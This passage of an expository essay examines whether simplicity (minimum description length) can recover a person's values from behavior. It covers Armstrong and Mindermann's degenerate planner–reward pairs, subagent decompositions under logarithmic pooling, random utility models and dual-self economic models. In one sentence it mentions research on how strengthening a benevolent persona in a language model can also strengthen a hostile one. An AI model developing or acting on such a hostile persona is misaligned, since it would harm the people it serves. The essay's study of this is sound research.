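
Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim to show that MDL would actually choose a degenerate pair. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they conjecture that any reasonable pair is considerably longer than the shortest pair. They don't prove this, and they say a precise definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the whole problem, but they give three reasons to believe the conjecture.

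One reason is that human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair has to imply how strong this anchoring effect is in every situation, not just that it exists, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Recognizing a face and following a conversation are very hard to write down as a program even though people find them simple, and the same may be true of understanding bias.

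They also argue that judgments about rationality include a lot of information that isn't in the policy. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of decision theory, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values. A division of Ruth's policy into values and mistakes therefore depends partly on who makes it and what that person experienced beforehand.

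The last reason is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior and haven't found one. For example, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail, so the common assumption in economics that people choose what they prefer can lead to the wrong values.

In the version that the NeurIPS reviewers read, Armstrong and Mindermann made this claim an assumption of a formal theorem. One reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in their response convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version calls the claim a conjecture, which is a fairer description.

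### Could the sensible pair be the shortest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, questioned the conjecture in an online exchange with Armstrong and others. He pointed out that the sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Ruth's behavior comes from a large and messy brain, so every description of it is long. Suppose the shortest program for her policy works by computing her real reward function and running her real planner on it. The indifferent pair also has to include a program for her policy, and the shortest one available already contains the sensible pair. The indifferent pair would therefore be longer by the few bits needed for the wrapper, and MDL would choose the sensible pair.

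Kokotajlo was right that the proof leaves open the possibility that the sensible pair is the simplest. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are at most c bits above the minimum, which is consistent with the sensible pair being the minimum. He didn't claim that the sensible pair is the simplest, and he suspected for other reasons that brevity isn't enough to recover a person's values.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought this unlikely. He argued that for any policy there are probably many pairs, say N, about as long as the correct one. If correctness has no bearing on which pair is shortest, the correct one has only about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that even small differences in length matter. Adding a pointless twist to a theory always makes it longer, so a search for the shortest theory will never choose the twisted version over the original.

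That reply works for rivals made by adding something to the correct pair, but not for rivals that produce the behavior in some other way. Ho and colleagues' robot is a small example. It followed a person's 33-instruction program when 26 instructions would have been enough, so a preference for simplicity would favor the shorter program over the person's own. Shah also doubted that anything like a reward function in people's heads drives what they do. If nothing does, the shortest program for Ruth's policy won't contain a planner and a reward function, and an observer who wants a pair will have to impose one. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He expected the shortest program to have many components, and people to argue about which of them a helper should respect and which a helper should improve on.

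Kokotajlo also described a case in which brevity seems to give the right answer. A man says that he cares about the poor, but he gives little, and he gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. An observer can explain this by a desire to help plus a list of special excuses, or by a desire to look generous. The second explanation is shorter, and most people would believe it. However, they may believe it partly because they expect it to predict his behavior better in new situations, such as a chance to give anonymously. Two pairs that are compatible with the man's whole policy make the same predictions in those situations too, so predictive success can't favor one over the other.

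### How much extra information is a list of mistakes?

Armstrong's main reply was that the sensible pair has to encode which actions are mistakes, such as that paying more because of a social security number is a bias, while paying more for better-tasting chocolate isn't. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because nothing is ever a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and everything is under the anti-greedy pair. He compared this to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another into the same picture plus a complicated second one that is at least partly independent of it, the second file has to be larger.

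Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the information about mistakes follows from the policy in some simple way, the second picture isn't independent of the first, and the file needn't be much larger.

Armstrong made the disagreement more precise with a counting argument. Suppose the sensible pair is k bits longer than the shortest program for Ruth's policy. Apart from a constant factor, at most 2ᵏ programs of that length or less can produce the policy. Someone who already knows the policy could therefore identify the sensible pair by giving its position in a list of those programs, which takes about k bits. If k is 50, about six characters of text would be enough to separate Ruth's values from her mistakes.

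This also helps us judge the three reasons for the conjecture. The complexity of human biases isn't enough by itself, because biases affect behavior and so make the policy complex too. The long history of failed attempts is also weak evidence. One short recipe for getting from behavior to values would be to find the shortest program that produces the behavior and read the values off it. Nobody has tried this, because no method can find the shortest program in general, so the failed attempts don't include it.

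The variation in human judgment is much better evidence. A degenerate pair beats the sensible pair whenever the sensible pair is more than c bits above the minimum. Suppose people's standards for identifying mistakes differ on 100 independent yes-or-no questions that Ruth's behavior doesn't answer. Specifying one set of standards then takes 100 bits, which is enough for a degenerate pair to win if c is 50. An observer who tries to save those bits by using Ruth's own standards still has to specify which of her answers about her mistakes to trust. Whatever she would answer is already part of her policy, but it changes with the order of the questions.

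The conjecture is therefore plausible but not established. Even if it is false, that would help MDL little, because the sensible pair could be simpler than each degenerate pair by at most c bits, and a different choice of language could change the order.

Excluding the degenerate pairs by hand doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong said that two bits would be enough to rule out all three, but that other pairs almost as bad would replace them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, because each puts nearly all the complexity on one side. But an observer could then combine two of them, and say that Ruth values nothing and follows a script in the mornings, and wants to do whatever she does in the evenings. Armstrong expected that anyone who kept adding rules to exclude such pairs would end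 up specifying the sensible pair directly.

### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's broadest objection was that the argument, if it worked, would undermine physics. Physicists explain a history of events E by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This division also has degenerate versions, such as empty initial conditions with the law "E happens", or initial conditions equal to E with a law that returns them unchanged. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest program for E. Yet most people think that a preference for simplicity helps physicists find the real laws.

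Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict events. With unlimited data and computing power they could predict everything, while someone looking for Ruth's values would still have a choice to make. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which they work out by applying the same laws to different initial conditions. If the law is just "E happens", the result is E whatever the initial conditions are.

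Both are right about what physicists do, but another participant in the exchange identified a better reason to treat the cases differently. Physicists see the same laws operate on many states of the world, and each step from one state to the next tests those laws again. An observer sees Ruth's planner operate on only one reward function, and never sees the function itself. Paying her to work doesn't help, because her policy already includes what she does when someone offers her money. The payment changes her situation but not her reward function.

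The comparison also fails for opposite signs. Kokotajlo argued that if brevity can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), it can't distinguish any theory from a version with two changes that cancel out, and would be useless everywhere. Physicists could make such a change by swapping the signs of all electric charges, and their predictions would stay the same. The swap is harmless because they always use the charges and the laws together. But a helper uses the reward function without the planner, so acting on the wrong sign would be disastrous for Ruth.

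### Counting running time as well

A speed prior penalizes slow programs as well as long ones. Kokotajlo thought it more suitable for finite minds, and gave a fanciful example of what can go wrong without it. A short program could simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants eventually simulate ours and write out one person's whole policy in flaming letters. The program could then read the letters, which might make it the shortest description of that person. A speed prior would exclude it because it would take an extremely long time to run.

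Armstrong and Mindermann show that a speed prior doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. They consider two measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the programs for p and R. The indifferent pair does well on both because its planner doesn't use the reward function and takes about as long to run as the policy.

If the greedy planner checks every action to find the one with the highest reward, it runs the whole policy once per action. With a thousand actions, this multiplies the running time by about a thousand. The logarithm then adds only 10 bits, but the other measure would penalize it heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this delay by letting the planner read the reward function's program. If the planner recognizes a program of the form "1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else", it runs π once and returns the result. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs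 are then only slightly longer and slower than the policy.

Kokotajlo still thought that the sensible pair might rank first when speed counts. The proof allows this, as it does when only length counts. But the indifferent pair can run the same program as the sensible pair and ignore the reward function, so the two can't differ much under a speed prior.

### Recent work on inferring values

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found conditions under which observers can learn something about a person's values, but these conditions include assumptions about the planner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. In one version, the learner has "no regret", meaning the average loss from acting suboptimally shrinks toward zero. In another, the learner's behavior approaches a pattern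 in which a fixed formula gives better actions higher probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's reward function, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

The no-regret assumption, that a person eventually acts well, excludes the anti-greedy pair, since someone who always does what she least wants never improves. It doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because if Ruth's reward is zero whatever she does, she can't have any regret. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair either, because that pair makes her behavior optimal from the start.

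Simplicity can help when researchers fix the planner in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that Ng and Russell's original method implicitly favors reward functions in which most of the entries are zero. With a rational planner, this narrows down the candidates, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption that the person is rational. If she has systematic biases, the method will find a simple reward function that treats them as things she wants.

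The planner also matters when a person has more than one set of values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers someone choosing between two options that their two utility functions rank in opposite orders. Such a person can be fully rational and still look like someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. The apparent error rate varies with the options and how each utility function values them. An observer who assumes a constant error rate gets a short description with one set of values and some mistakes, while one who allows two utility functions has more to describe but may not need to count any choice as a mistake.

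## What changes when one planner is replaced by several subagents?

Dividing Ruth into subagents does not avoid the trouble with planners and reward functions, even though a worker and a comfort-seeker sound more like real parts of her than a planner that ignores its reward function. A combination rule turns what the subagents want into behavior, as a planner does with a reward function, and it allows the same tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their result for one planner and one reward function, so extending it to several subagents is an inference, though a small one.

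### One subagent that holds the whole policy

The argument has four steps:

1. Let D be the shortest decomposition that reproduces a policy π, with subagents s₁, …, sₙ and combination rule F.
2. Running F on the subagents gives π, so a short instruction turns the program for D into a program for π.
3. Another short instruction turns π into a single subagent, s_π, which values whatever π does at 1 and everything else at 0.
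4. Add the rule F₁, "do what the only subagent wants most". The result reproduces π, and

K(s_π, F₁) ≤ K(s₁, …, sₙ, F) + c.

Steps 3 and 4 are the published construction of the greedy pair, with a subagent in place of a reward function. The inference is in step 2, where the program runs a combination rule on a list of subagents instead of a planner on one reward function. The construction still works because it only needs to run the decomposition, whatever it contains.

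So an account of Ruth with just one subagent is at most c bits longer than the shortest account of her, however many subagents she has. It isn't necessarily the shortest, though. If the shortest program for her policy works by running a worker and a comfort-seeker, an account with those two subagents can be up to c bits shorter, as Kokotajlo argued for planners.

Accounts with many subagents are nearly as short. Suppose the combination rule returns π whatever the subagents want, and Ruth has n identical subagents that want nothing. Such accounts differ only in n. In Grünwald's code for whole numbers, encoding n = 100 takes only about 13 bits more than encoding n = 1.

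The problem of opposite values also gets worse. With one planner and one reward function, the observer could reverse the reward function and have the planner reverse it back. With n subagents, the observer can reverse any subset of their reward functions, giving 2ⁿ versions of the same decomposition. Specifying which ones to reverse takes n bits. For example, Ruth's comfort-seeker could become a subagent that loves effort, under a rule that gives its wishes negative weight. A friend who tried to please this subagent would make her evenings harder.

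Most modelers would reject a negative weight, and Lee and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more. This restriction is sensible, but it is an assumption about what it means to be part of a person. Ruth's behavior doesn't support it, because the version with the negative weight predicts the same evenings.

The inference also depends on using a general-purpose language. In a narrower code, where every subagent must be a ranking of the options, one subagent often can't represent the whole policy. For example, no single ranking reproduces the choices of the restaurant customer who switches between steak and chicken. An observer can avoid this result by restricting the code, but then the restriction determines how many subagents people have.

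### Splitting an agent into any number of subagents

Subagents that want nothing are easy to dismiss, but the choice among other subagents is still unlimited. Lee and colleagues proved that this is true even if an observer always combines the subagents by logarithmic pooling and requires them all to differ and to influence what the person does.

In their framework, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it gives higher probabilities to the outcomes it favors. Their Theorem 11 applies to any agent P that gives every outcome a positive probability. For any n of at least two, and any n weights that sum to 1 with at least two of them positive, there are n subagents, all different from one another and from P, that pool exactly to P under those weights.

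The proof is simple. The observer chooses all the subagents except one, more or less freely, and then calculates the last one to make up the difference. If there are two subagents with weights β₁ and β₂, and the observer chooses Q for the second, the first must be

P₁ ∝ P^(1/β₁) · Q^(−β₂/β₁),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With equal weights this is P²/Q.

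Suppose a person spends a free hour eating with probability 1/2, working with probability 1/4 and resting with probability 1/4. The observer believes that one of two equal subagents is keen on work, and assigns it probabilities of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) for the same activities. To find the other subagent's probabilities, the observer squares the person's, which gives (1/4, 1/16, 1/16). Dividing these by the first subagent's probabilities gives (1, 1/8, 1/4), and rescaling to sum to 1 gives (8/11, 1/11, 2/11). So the other subagent is mostly interested in food.

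We can check this by multiplying the two subagents' probabilities for each activity and taking the square root, which gives 0.426 for eating and 0.213 for each of the others. Eating is twice as likely as either alternative, as it should be.

Other choices work just as well:

| Subagent the observer chooses (eat, work, rest) | Subagent that makes up the difference |
|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 8/11, 1/11, 2/11 |
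| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 8/11, 2/11, 1/11 |
| 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 |
| 0.2%, 99.7%, 0.1% | 66.6%, 0.03%, 33.3% |

These four pairs of subagents describe the same person. In the last pair, a subagent that is fanatical about work shares control with one that almost never works, and together they work a quarter of the time.

Each subagent in the table has the whole person's probabilities, adjusted by a tilt, which is a set of factors that raise some probabilities and lower others before rescaling. In the last pair, one subagent multiplies the probability of work by 1,000 and the other divides it by 1,000. Any tilt works if the other subagent has the opposite one. If the weights are unequal, the subagent with less weight needs a stronger tilt to balance the other.

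Theorem 12 covers an observer who is already sure of some of the subagents. Suppose a therapist is convinced that this person has a part that longs to rest and another that fears it. By the theorem, she can keep both, with positive weights, and find two or more further subagents that make the pool equal P, so the person's behavior can't show that she is wrong. The same is true of any other list of fixed subagents that give every outcome some probability.

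A person's behavior can contradict a proposed division into subagents only if one of the subagents gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the subagents' probabilities, so a zero from any subagent with positive weight makes the pooled probability zero. If the person ever rests, then no subagent with positive weight can give resting a probability of zero.

Lee and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because a person may have any number of overlapping desires. They developed the theory for neural networks, and they warn that humans may not be able to interpret the components or find them in the mechanism. The same caution applies equally to people, because the existence of a split follows from arithmetic and would hold even for someone with no inner parts.

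### Drives that cancel

The consequences for MDL are inferred from these theorems. All the splits in the table fit the person's record equally well, so their MDL scores differ only in the length of the subagents' descriptions.

The shortest way to describe a split is to state P once and then the tilt. With 100 observations, stating P takes 6.6 bits, because two of its three probabilities are free to vary. Naming the activity to tilt takes another 1.6 bits, choosing the strength from a list of sixteen takes 4, and saying "two subagents" instead of "one" takes 2. The split therefore needs at least 7.6 more bits than a single planner and saves none. Under MDL, one planner is better than two subagents, and better than any larger number for the same reason.

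This holds only for crude MDL, because normalized maximum likelihood gives the same complexity to models that can produce the same behavior.

MDL is right to reject the split if the observer made up the tilts, but it would also reject the split if the drives were real. Suppose the person in the last row of the table does have a passion for work and an equally strong dread of it. MDL would still select the description of someone with a mild interest in work and no conflict. If the passion's share of the weight then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the probability that the person works jumps from 25% to 77%, which that description gives no reason to expect.

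If the record includes such a change, the two descriptions no longer fit it equally well, and MDL may accept the two drives. Drives that an observer misses only for lack of data are a separate problem. The case is harder when the passion and the dread balance in every situation, because even the complete policy then contains no evidence of them.

Another theorem by Lee and colleagues suggests how opposed drives could come to balance. If one subagent gains weight while the agent's overall behavior hardly changes, then either subagents that oppose it have also gained weight or subagents that align with it have lost some. The theorem applies to small changes. Lee and colleagues use it to explain how strengthening a benevolent persona in a language model can also strengthen a hostile one. In a person, if Ruth became more ambitious over a year but spent her evenings the same way, her reluctance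 to work may have grown too. Someone who knew only how she spent her evenings would have no reason to suspect either change.

A defender of MDL could argue that a model should leave out drives that have no effect on anything a person would ever do. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but less convincing if the aim is to help the person, because being torn between two strong drives may feel very different from being mildly interested. In practice, a torn person would probably hesitate or complain, and an observer who counts these as behavior would have to explain them. Perfect cancellation is therefore an extreme case, but drives will seem to cancel more often the more narrowly an observer defines behavior.

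### Requiring every subagent to gain

Perhaps a condition other than brevity could pick out the right split. Lee and colleagues are mainly interested in groups whose members all benefit from belonging. They set a subagent's utility for an outcome equal to the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Subagent i gains from joining the pool if

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

is positive, where E_P is the average under the pool's probabilities and E_Pᵢ is the average under its own.

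In the first row of the table, the keen worker loses 0.25 and the subagent that likes food loses 0.61, using base-2 logarithms. With this person's probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, every possible split includes at least one subagent that fails to gain. An observer who required every subagent to gain would therefore have to leave this person undivided, as MDL does.

Other people can be divided under this condition. Lee and colleagues prove that mutual gain is possible whenever there are at least three outcomes. Their proof uses subagents that share a favorite outcome and differ about something rare. Suppose two equal subagents each rest 89.9% of the time. One eats 10% of the time and works 0.1%, while the other eats 0.1% and works 10%. Together they rest 97.8% of the time, and each gains 0.19.

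But the condition never identifies a single split. If both subagents gain, tilting them very slightly in opposite directions leaves the pool unchanged and both gains positive, so infinitely many other pairs also meet the condition. Lee and colleagues also prove that a subagent that gains can sometimes be split into two, one of which loses, without changing the pool. So whether all of a person's parts are better off together depends on how finely the observer divides the person.

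### A conflict about money or about noise

Under logarithmic pooling, MDL can at least favor the undivided agent over the divided ones. When subagents take turns at random, two different conflicts can have descriptions of the same length, so MDL can't distinguish between them.

In what economists call the random utility model, a person has several preference orderings, draws one at random for each choice according to fixed probabilities, and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The observer knows how often the person picks each option from every menu.

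Suppose Theo chooses among four ways to spend an evening. An audiobook is cheap and quiet, a band is expensive and loud, a carnival is free and loud, and a dinner is expensive and quiet. Two accounts of him fit equally well:

| Account | Ordering he uses half the time | Ordering he uses the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict about money | Thrifty: audiobook, band, carnival, dinner | Extravagant: band, audiobook, dinner, carnival |
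| Conflict about noise | Quiet: audiobook, band, dinner, carnival | Lively: band, audiobook, carnival, dinner |

Under either account, if the audiobook and the band are both available, Theo picks each half the time. If only one of them is available, he always picks it. If neither is, he picks the carnival or the dinner, each half the time. The accounts therefore give the same frequencies on every menu, although they share no ordering.

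The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998, using letters for the options. Turansick (2021) explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* what is missing from the data. An observer can learn how often Theo prefers the audiobook to the band and how often he prefers the carnival to the dinner, but not how often he has both preferences at once.

MDL can't supply the missing information. An ordering of four options takes 4.6 bits, so each account takes 9.2 bits for its two orderings, and the record takes the same number of bits under both. Any code that treats the options alike must give both accounts the same length, because exchanging the words "carnival" and "dinner" turns one account into the other. A code with a short word for thrift and no word for quiet would favor the account with the conflict about money, but only because of the code's vocabulary.

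MDL does rule out mixtures of the two accounts, because they need four orderings and are therefore too long. Theo could also follow the money account on 30% of evenings and the noise account on the rest, or mix them in any other proportion, and his choices would look the same.

The result changes if the code allows ties in an ordering. Theo might be a single agent who likes the audiobook and the band equally, likes the carnival and the dinner equally but less, and tosses a coin when he is indifferent. To describe him, the sender only has to name the two better options, which takes 2.6 bits. Even the most compact code for the two conflicts takes 1 bit more, because it has to specify which conflict he has. So MDL selects the description in which Theo isn't torn at all if the code allows ties, and otherwise doesn't determine whether he is torn about money or noise.

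Turansick proved exactly when such ties occur. A set of orderings has a rival if two of them put the same group of options on top but arrange both that group and the remaining options differently. The observer can then exchange their lower parts, as in Theo's case. This can't happen with three options or fewer. It also wouldn't happen to the restaurant customer if he switched between his two orderings at random, because they differ only in how they rank steak and chicken.

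With four or more options, many different mixtures of orderings can produce the same choices. This happens whenever a person sometimes uses each possible ordering. It also happens whenever a person follows the Luce model, a common model of noisy choice in which each option has a weight and the person picks it with a probability proportional to that weight. The weights are unique up to scale. The Luce model describes one noisy agent with one number per option, while a mixture may need many orderings to describe the same choices.

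An observer who has only choice frequencies can't avoid this problem by asking which orderings a person uses and ignoring their probabilities. Turansick proved that choice frequencies determine the set of orderings only when they also determine the probabilities. Chambers and Turansick (2024) found that, as the number of options grows, a model that always gives unique results can include only a vanishing fraction of the possible orderings.

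The observer needs a further assumption to choose between Theo's two conflicts. One method, which Turansick attributes to Apesteguia and colleagues, starts from an outside ranking of the options. It requires the person's orderings to form a sequence in which each pair of options changes places at most once, always in the direction of that ranking. Ranking Theo's options by price leaves only the conflict about money, while ranking them by noise leaves only the conflict about noise. The method gives a unique answer, but the observer's choice of ranking determines which one.

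*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists other restrictions that make the answer unique. For example, the observer can study choices between gambles and assume that every ordering follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Turansick describes a result by Lin that relaxing this assumption even slightly allows more than one answer again.

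Richer data, such as Theo's second choices, can also help, because the frequencies of his first choices can't distinguish a conflict about money from one about noise. Suppose he chooses the audiobook one evening, but it won't play and the band has sold out. Assuming he is still using the same ordering, he will go to the carnival if the conflict is about money, or out to dinner if it is about noise.

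## When does the shortest description merge or split drives wrongly?

MDL couldn't settle whether Theo is torn about money or about noise. In other cases it gives a definite answer that most people would reject, because the shortest description merges drives that seem separate or splits a drive that seems unified. An observer can call such an answer wrong only by comparing it with how the person's brain works, what she says about herself, or what would help her. These standards can conflict, and sometimes the shortest description is more sensible than the intuition against it.

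### Drives that act together

Suppose Omar eats and drinks at every meal and does neither in between. An observer who checks on him 1,000 times can explain the whole record with one drive, a wish for meals. Separate drives for hunger and thirst predict the same behavior but take about 11 more bits to describe: 4 to name a second feature, 5 for its strength, and 2 to encode the number of drives as two instead of one.

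A little variety is enough to reverse this. If Omar drinks without eating on two hot afternoons, listing those exceptions takes 19 bits. A separate thirst drive that predicts them takes only 11 bits, so adding it shortens the description, provided the record includes the temperature.

The single drive is wrong as an account of Omar's body, which regulates water and energy separately. Omar would also say that he gets both hungry and thirsty. A friend who cooks for him can usually treat the two as one drive without harm, but if she does so when packing for a long walk, she may give him only dry crackers and leave him thirsty.

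But people are sure there are two drives because of evidence outside this record. Everyone has been thirsty without being hungry. An observer who compressed the behavior of thousands of people together would describe both drives once and could then refer to them in Omar's case using few bits. Someone who had only ever seen Omar at meals would have no better reason to separate his hunger from his thirst than to separate his wish for bread from his wish for the butter on it.

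Other pairs are harder to separate, even for the person who has them. A man may be ambitious and also want to please a father who admires ambition. The two drives could favor the same choices for thirty years and start to favor different ones only when the father dies. Until then the man may not know how much of his effort comes from each, so his own account is no better than the observer's. A friend who helps him get a promotion may learn only afterward that he no longer wants it.

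### Drives that rarely act

A drive can also disappear from the shortest description because it seldom changes what a person does. For yes-or-no predictions, Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, give the number of bits needed to list a rule's exceptions as

log₂ C(m, k),

where m is the number of cases, k is the number that the rule gets wrong, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of m.

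Suppose Ines, an accountant, makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices at work. A rule about pay and convenience predicts all but three of them. In those three, she refuses to sign a false statement, although signing would be easier and more profitable. If describing her conscience takes 100 bits, including it shortens the total description only if listing the three exceptions would take more than 100 bits.

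| Choices that conscience changes, out of 10,000 | Bits to list them as exceptions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37 |
| 8 | 91 |
| 9 | 101 |
| 30 | 291 |

With three refusals, the shortest description gives Ines no conscience and lists the refusals as exceptions. Nine refusals are just enough to justify the bits needed to describe a conscience, and with 30, including one saves 191 bits, assuming that it predicts every refusal. The content of the refusals makes no difference, so declining to commit fraud and declining a cup of coffee each count as one exception. Drives that cancel exactly are the extreme case, because they leave no exceptions to list.

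A longer record would help. If Ines keeps refusing at the same rate, she will have refused eight times after about 27,000 choices, and listing eight exceptions in a record that long takes 102 bits. Recording that many choices would take over seven years at ten a day. An observer could instead assign more bits to errors about important choices, but the total would no longer measure length, and somebody would have to decide which choices are important.

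Ines might well call those three refusals the most characteristic things she did in that time. A helper who handled her paperwork according to the shortest description would sign the false statements for her. It is less clear what her brain would show. Her conscience might work constantly by keeping dishonest options from occurring to her, so others would see it only when somebody else proposed one.

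Still, three cases are weak evidence for something as complex as a conscience. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit accounts. If these were spread evenly over all the sets of three exceptions, about 2⁶³ of them would fit Ines's refusals perfectly, including some in which she is afraid of the auditors or dislikes the client. An observer who accepted a new drive on such evidence would also infer one from every careless mistake.

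The intuition that Ines has a conscience depends on knowing that most people have one. An observer can build that knowledge into the code by giving conscience a short name. If the account then takes 20 bits instead of 100, three refusals are enough to justify it.

### Planners and doers

Economists have described a person who plans to save and then spends both as one agent and as several. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) divides a person into a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, one for each moment, whom the planner can influence with effort. In this model, someone observed at 1,000 moments has 1,001 selves. The description is hardly longer than for two selves, because the doers are all alike and the sender describes them only once.

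Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned this idea into a game between a patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves. In each period, the long-run self can first change what the short-run self wants, though doing so lowers utility for both. The short-run self then does whatever it wants most. Both selves enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future.

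Fudenberg and Levine proved that this game gives the same choices as a problem with a single agent, who maximizes the discounted sum of

u(y, a) − C(y, a)

over time. Here u(y, a) is the immediate utility of action a in situation y, and C(y, a) is the cost of the self-control needed to make the short-run self choose a. The theorem assumes that self-control always costs something and that enough of it can produce any action, along with two technical conditions. It also assumes that each short-run self does what is best for itself and that the long-run self foresees this.

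The single agent is shorter to describe because the sender can leave out the game and transmit only the cost function. But the advantage is small. Fudenberg and Levine also show how to turn a suitable cost function back into a game, so a short program can convert either description into the other. As with the two equivalent readings of Ruth, a different code could reverse the choice of one agent under MDL.

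In the simplest version, the cost of self-control is proportional to the immediate utility that the person gives up, with a factor γ. If Ruth has a γ of 1, an evening's work takes 4 units of effort and another 4 of self-control. With a benefit of 6 the total is −2, so she watches television. With a benefit of 10 it is 2, so she works. These sums are exactly twice those of the agent who gives the future half weight. More generally, when a person makes just one choice under temptation, a self-control cost of γ has the same effect as a present bias in which everything later gets the weight

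β = 1/(1 + γ).

Fudenberg and Levine apply this to cash. Someone goes to the bank, where there is nothing to spend money on, and withdraws exactly what he should spend that night. At a nightclub he unexpectedly receives more. In their model, he spends the whole windfall if it is no more than γ times the cash he brought. If he brought $300 and γ is 0.35, he spends all of any windfall up to $105. An agent with David Laibson's form of present bias and a β of 0.74 does exactly the same.

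The match is less reliable when temptation recurs. Fudenberg and Levine point out that in ordinary savings problems the present-biased agent often has several equilibria, while their own model has one. An observer who uses present bias may then need extra bits to specify which equilibrium the person is in. There are several equilibria because economists usually treat the present-biased agent as a game between many selves, one for each period, so the description that looked like one agent may have the most selves.

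Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has one ranking for what she wants in advance and another for temptation. She matches the dual-self model only if the cost of self-control is proportional to the immediate appeal she gives up. Suppose instead that the cost is half the square of that appeal. Her overall values for broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream are 10, 7 and 0, and their immediate appeal is 0, 2 and 4. When only broccoli and yogurt are available, broccoli is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and yogurt 7, so she chooses broccoli. When ice cream is also available, broccoli is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and yogurt 7 − 2 = 5, so she chooses yogurt.

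With proportional costs, the ice cream would make broccoli and yogurt less attractive by the same amount, so it wouldn't change her choice between them. She would need two orderings under Kalai and colleagues' count, as the restaurant customer does, but Fudenberg and Levine describe her as one agent whose self-control gets harder the more of it she uses.

| Description with several selves | Description with one agent | When their choices match | Which is shorter |
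|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run and short-run selves | Cost of self-control | Always, under the theorem's assumptions | One agent, by a small fixed amount |
| The same, with proportional costs | Present bias, β = 1/(1 + γ) | In the nightclub, but not always when temptation recurs | About equal, with one number each |
| The same, with proportional costs | Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation | Always, if both use the same rankings | One agent, by a small amount |
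| Planner and Doer fighting for control | Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation | When choosing menus, but not when choosing from them | The record decides |

Later versions have more parts. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that a model with completely short-sighted selves is too sensitive to how the modeler divides up time. Adding a period in which nobody acts can change its predictions. They fixed this by letting the short-run self look a little way ahead, and they added a variable that tracks how much self-control the person has recently used.

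*Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009), an earlier version by the same economists, makes the number of selves adjustable. Each short-run self survives to the next day with probability μ, and otherwise a new one replaces it. When μ is 0, the person has the usual present bias, and as μ approaches 1, her discounting approaches the standard, consistent kind. She has about 36 selves in a year if μ is 0.9, since each lasts ten days on average, and 365 if μ is 0. The sender transmits one number in either case, so the extra 329 selves add practically nothing to the description length.

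Whether merging the planner and the doer is a mistake depends on the standard. Fudenberg and Levine cite brain scans that link impulsive behavior and long-term planning to different areas, and they consider their model a better fit for the brain than present bias, though still a crude one. But they accept that their two selves could be subsystems of a single self. The involvement of separate brain areas doesn't show that each area has its own goals.

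For a helper, the merger often makes no difference. The long-run self enjoys the same things in the present as the short-run selves, so Fudenberg and Levine use its utility to measure what is good for the person. They also describe how help can backfire. Some smokers buy single packs, although cartons are cheaper, to avoid keeping many cigarettes in the house. If a law allowed shops to sell cigarettes only on the first day of each month, some of these smokers would stock up and smoke more. A helper can foresee this from the cost of self-control, whether or not it comes from a conflict between two selves.

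Merging does more harm if the observer sees only what the person finally chooses. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, Ruth works even in a room with a television, but resisting it lowers her utility by 2 units. Bénabou and Pycia observe that this loss affects her welfare but not what she does in the evening. The shortest description of her evenings is therefore one person who prefers work and feels no temptation. A friend who relied on this description would see no reason to remove a television she never watches, even though she would pay to have it gone.

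### Hungry selves and sated selves

The shortest description can also easily split one drive into two when the drive changes with the state of the body. Suppose a woman buys cake when she shops on an empty stomach and salad after lunch. She needs two subagents if the code allows only fixed rankings, much as the recruiting officer needed an ordering for each field, but only one if the code allows a drive to get stronger with the time since the last meal.

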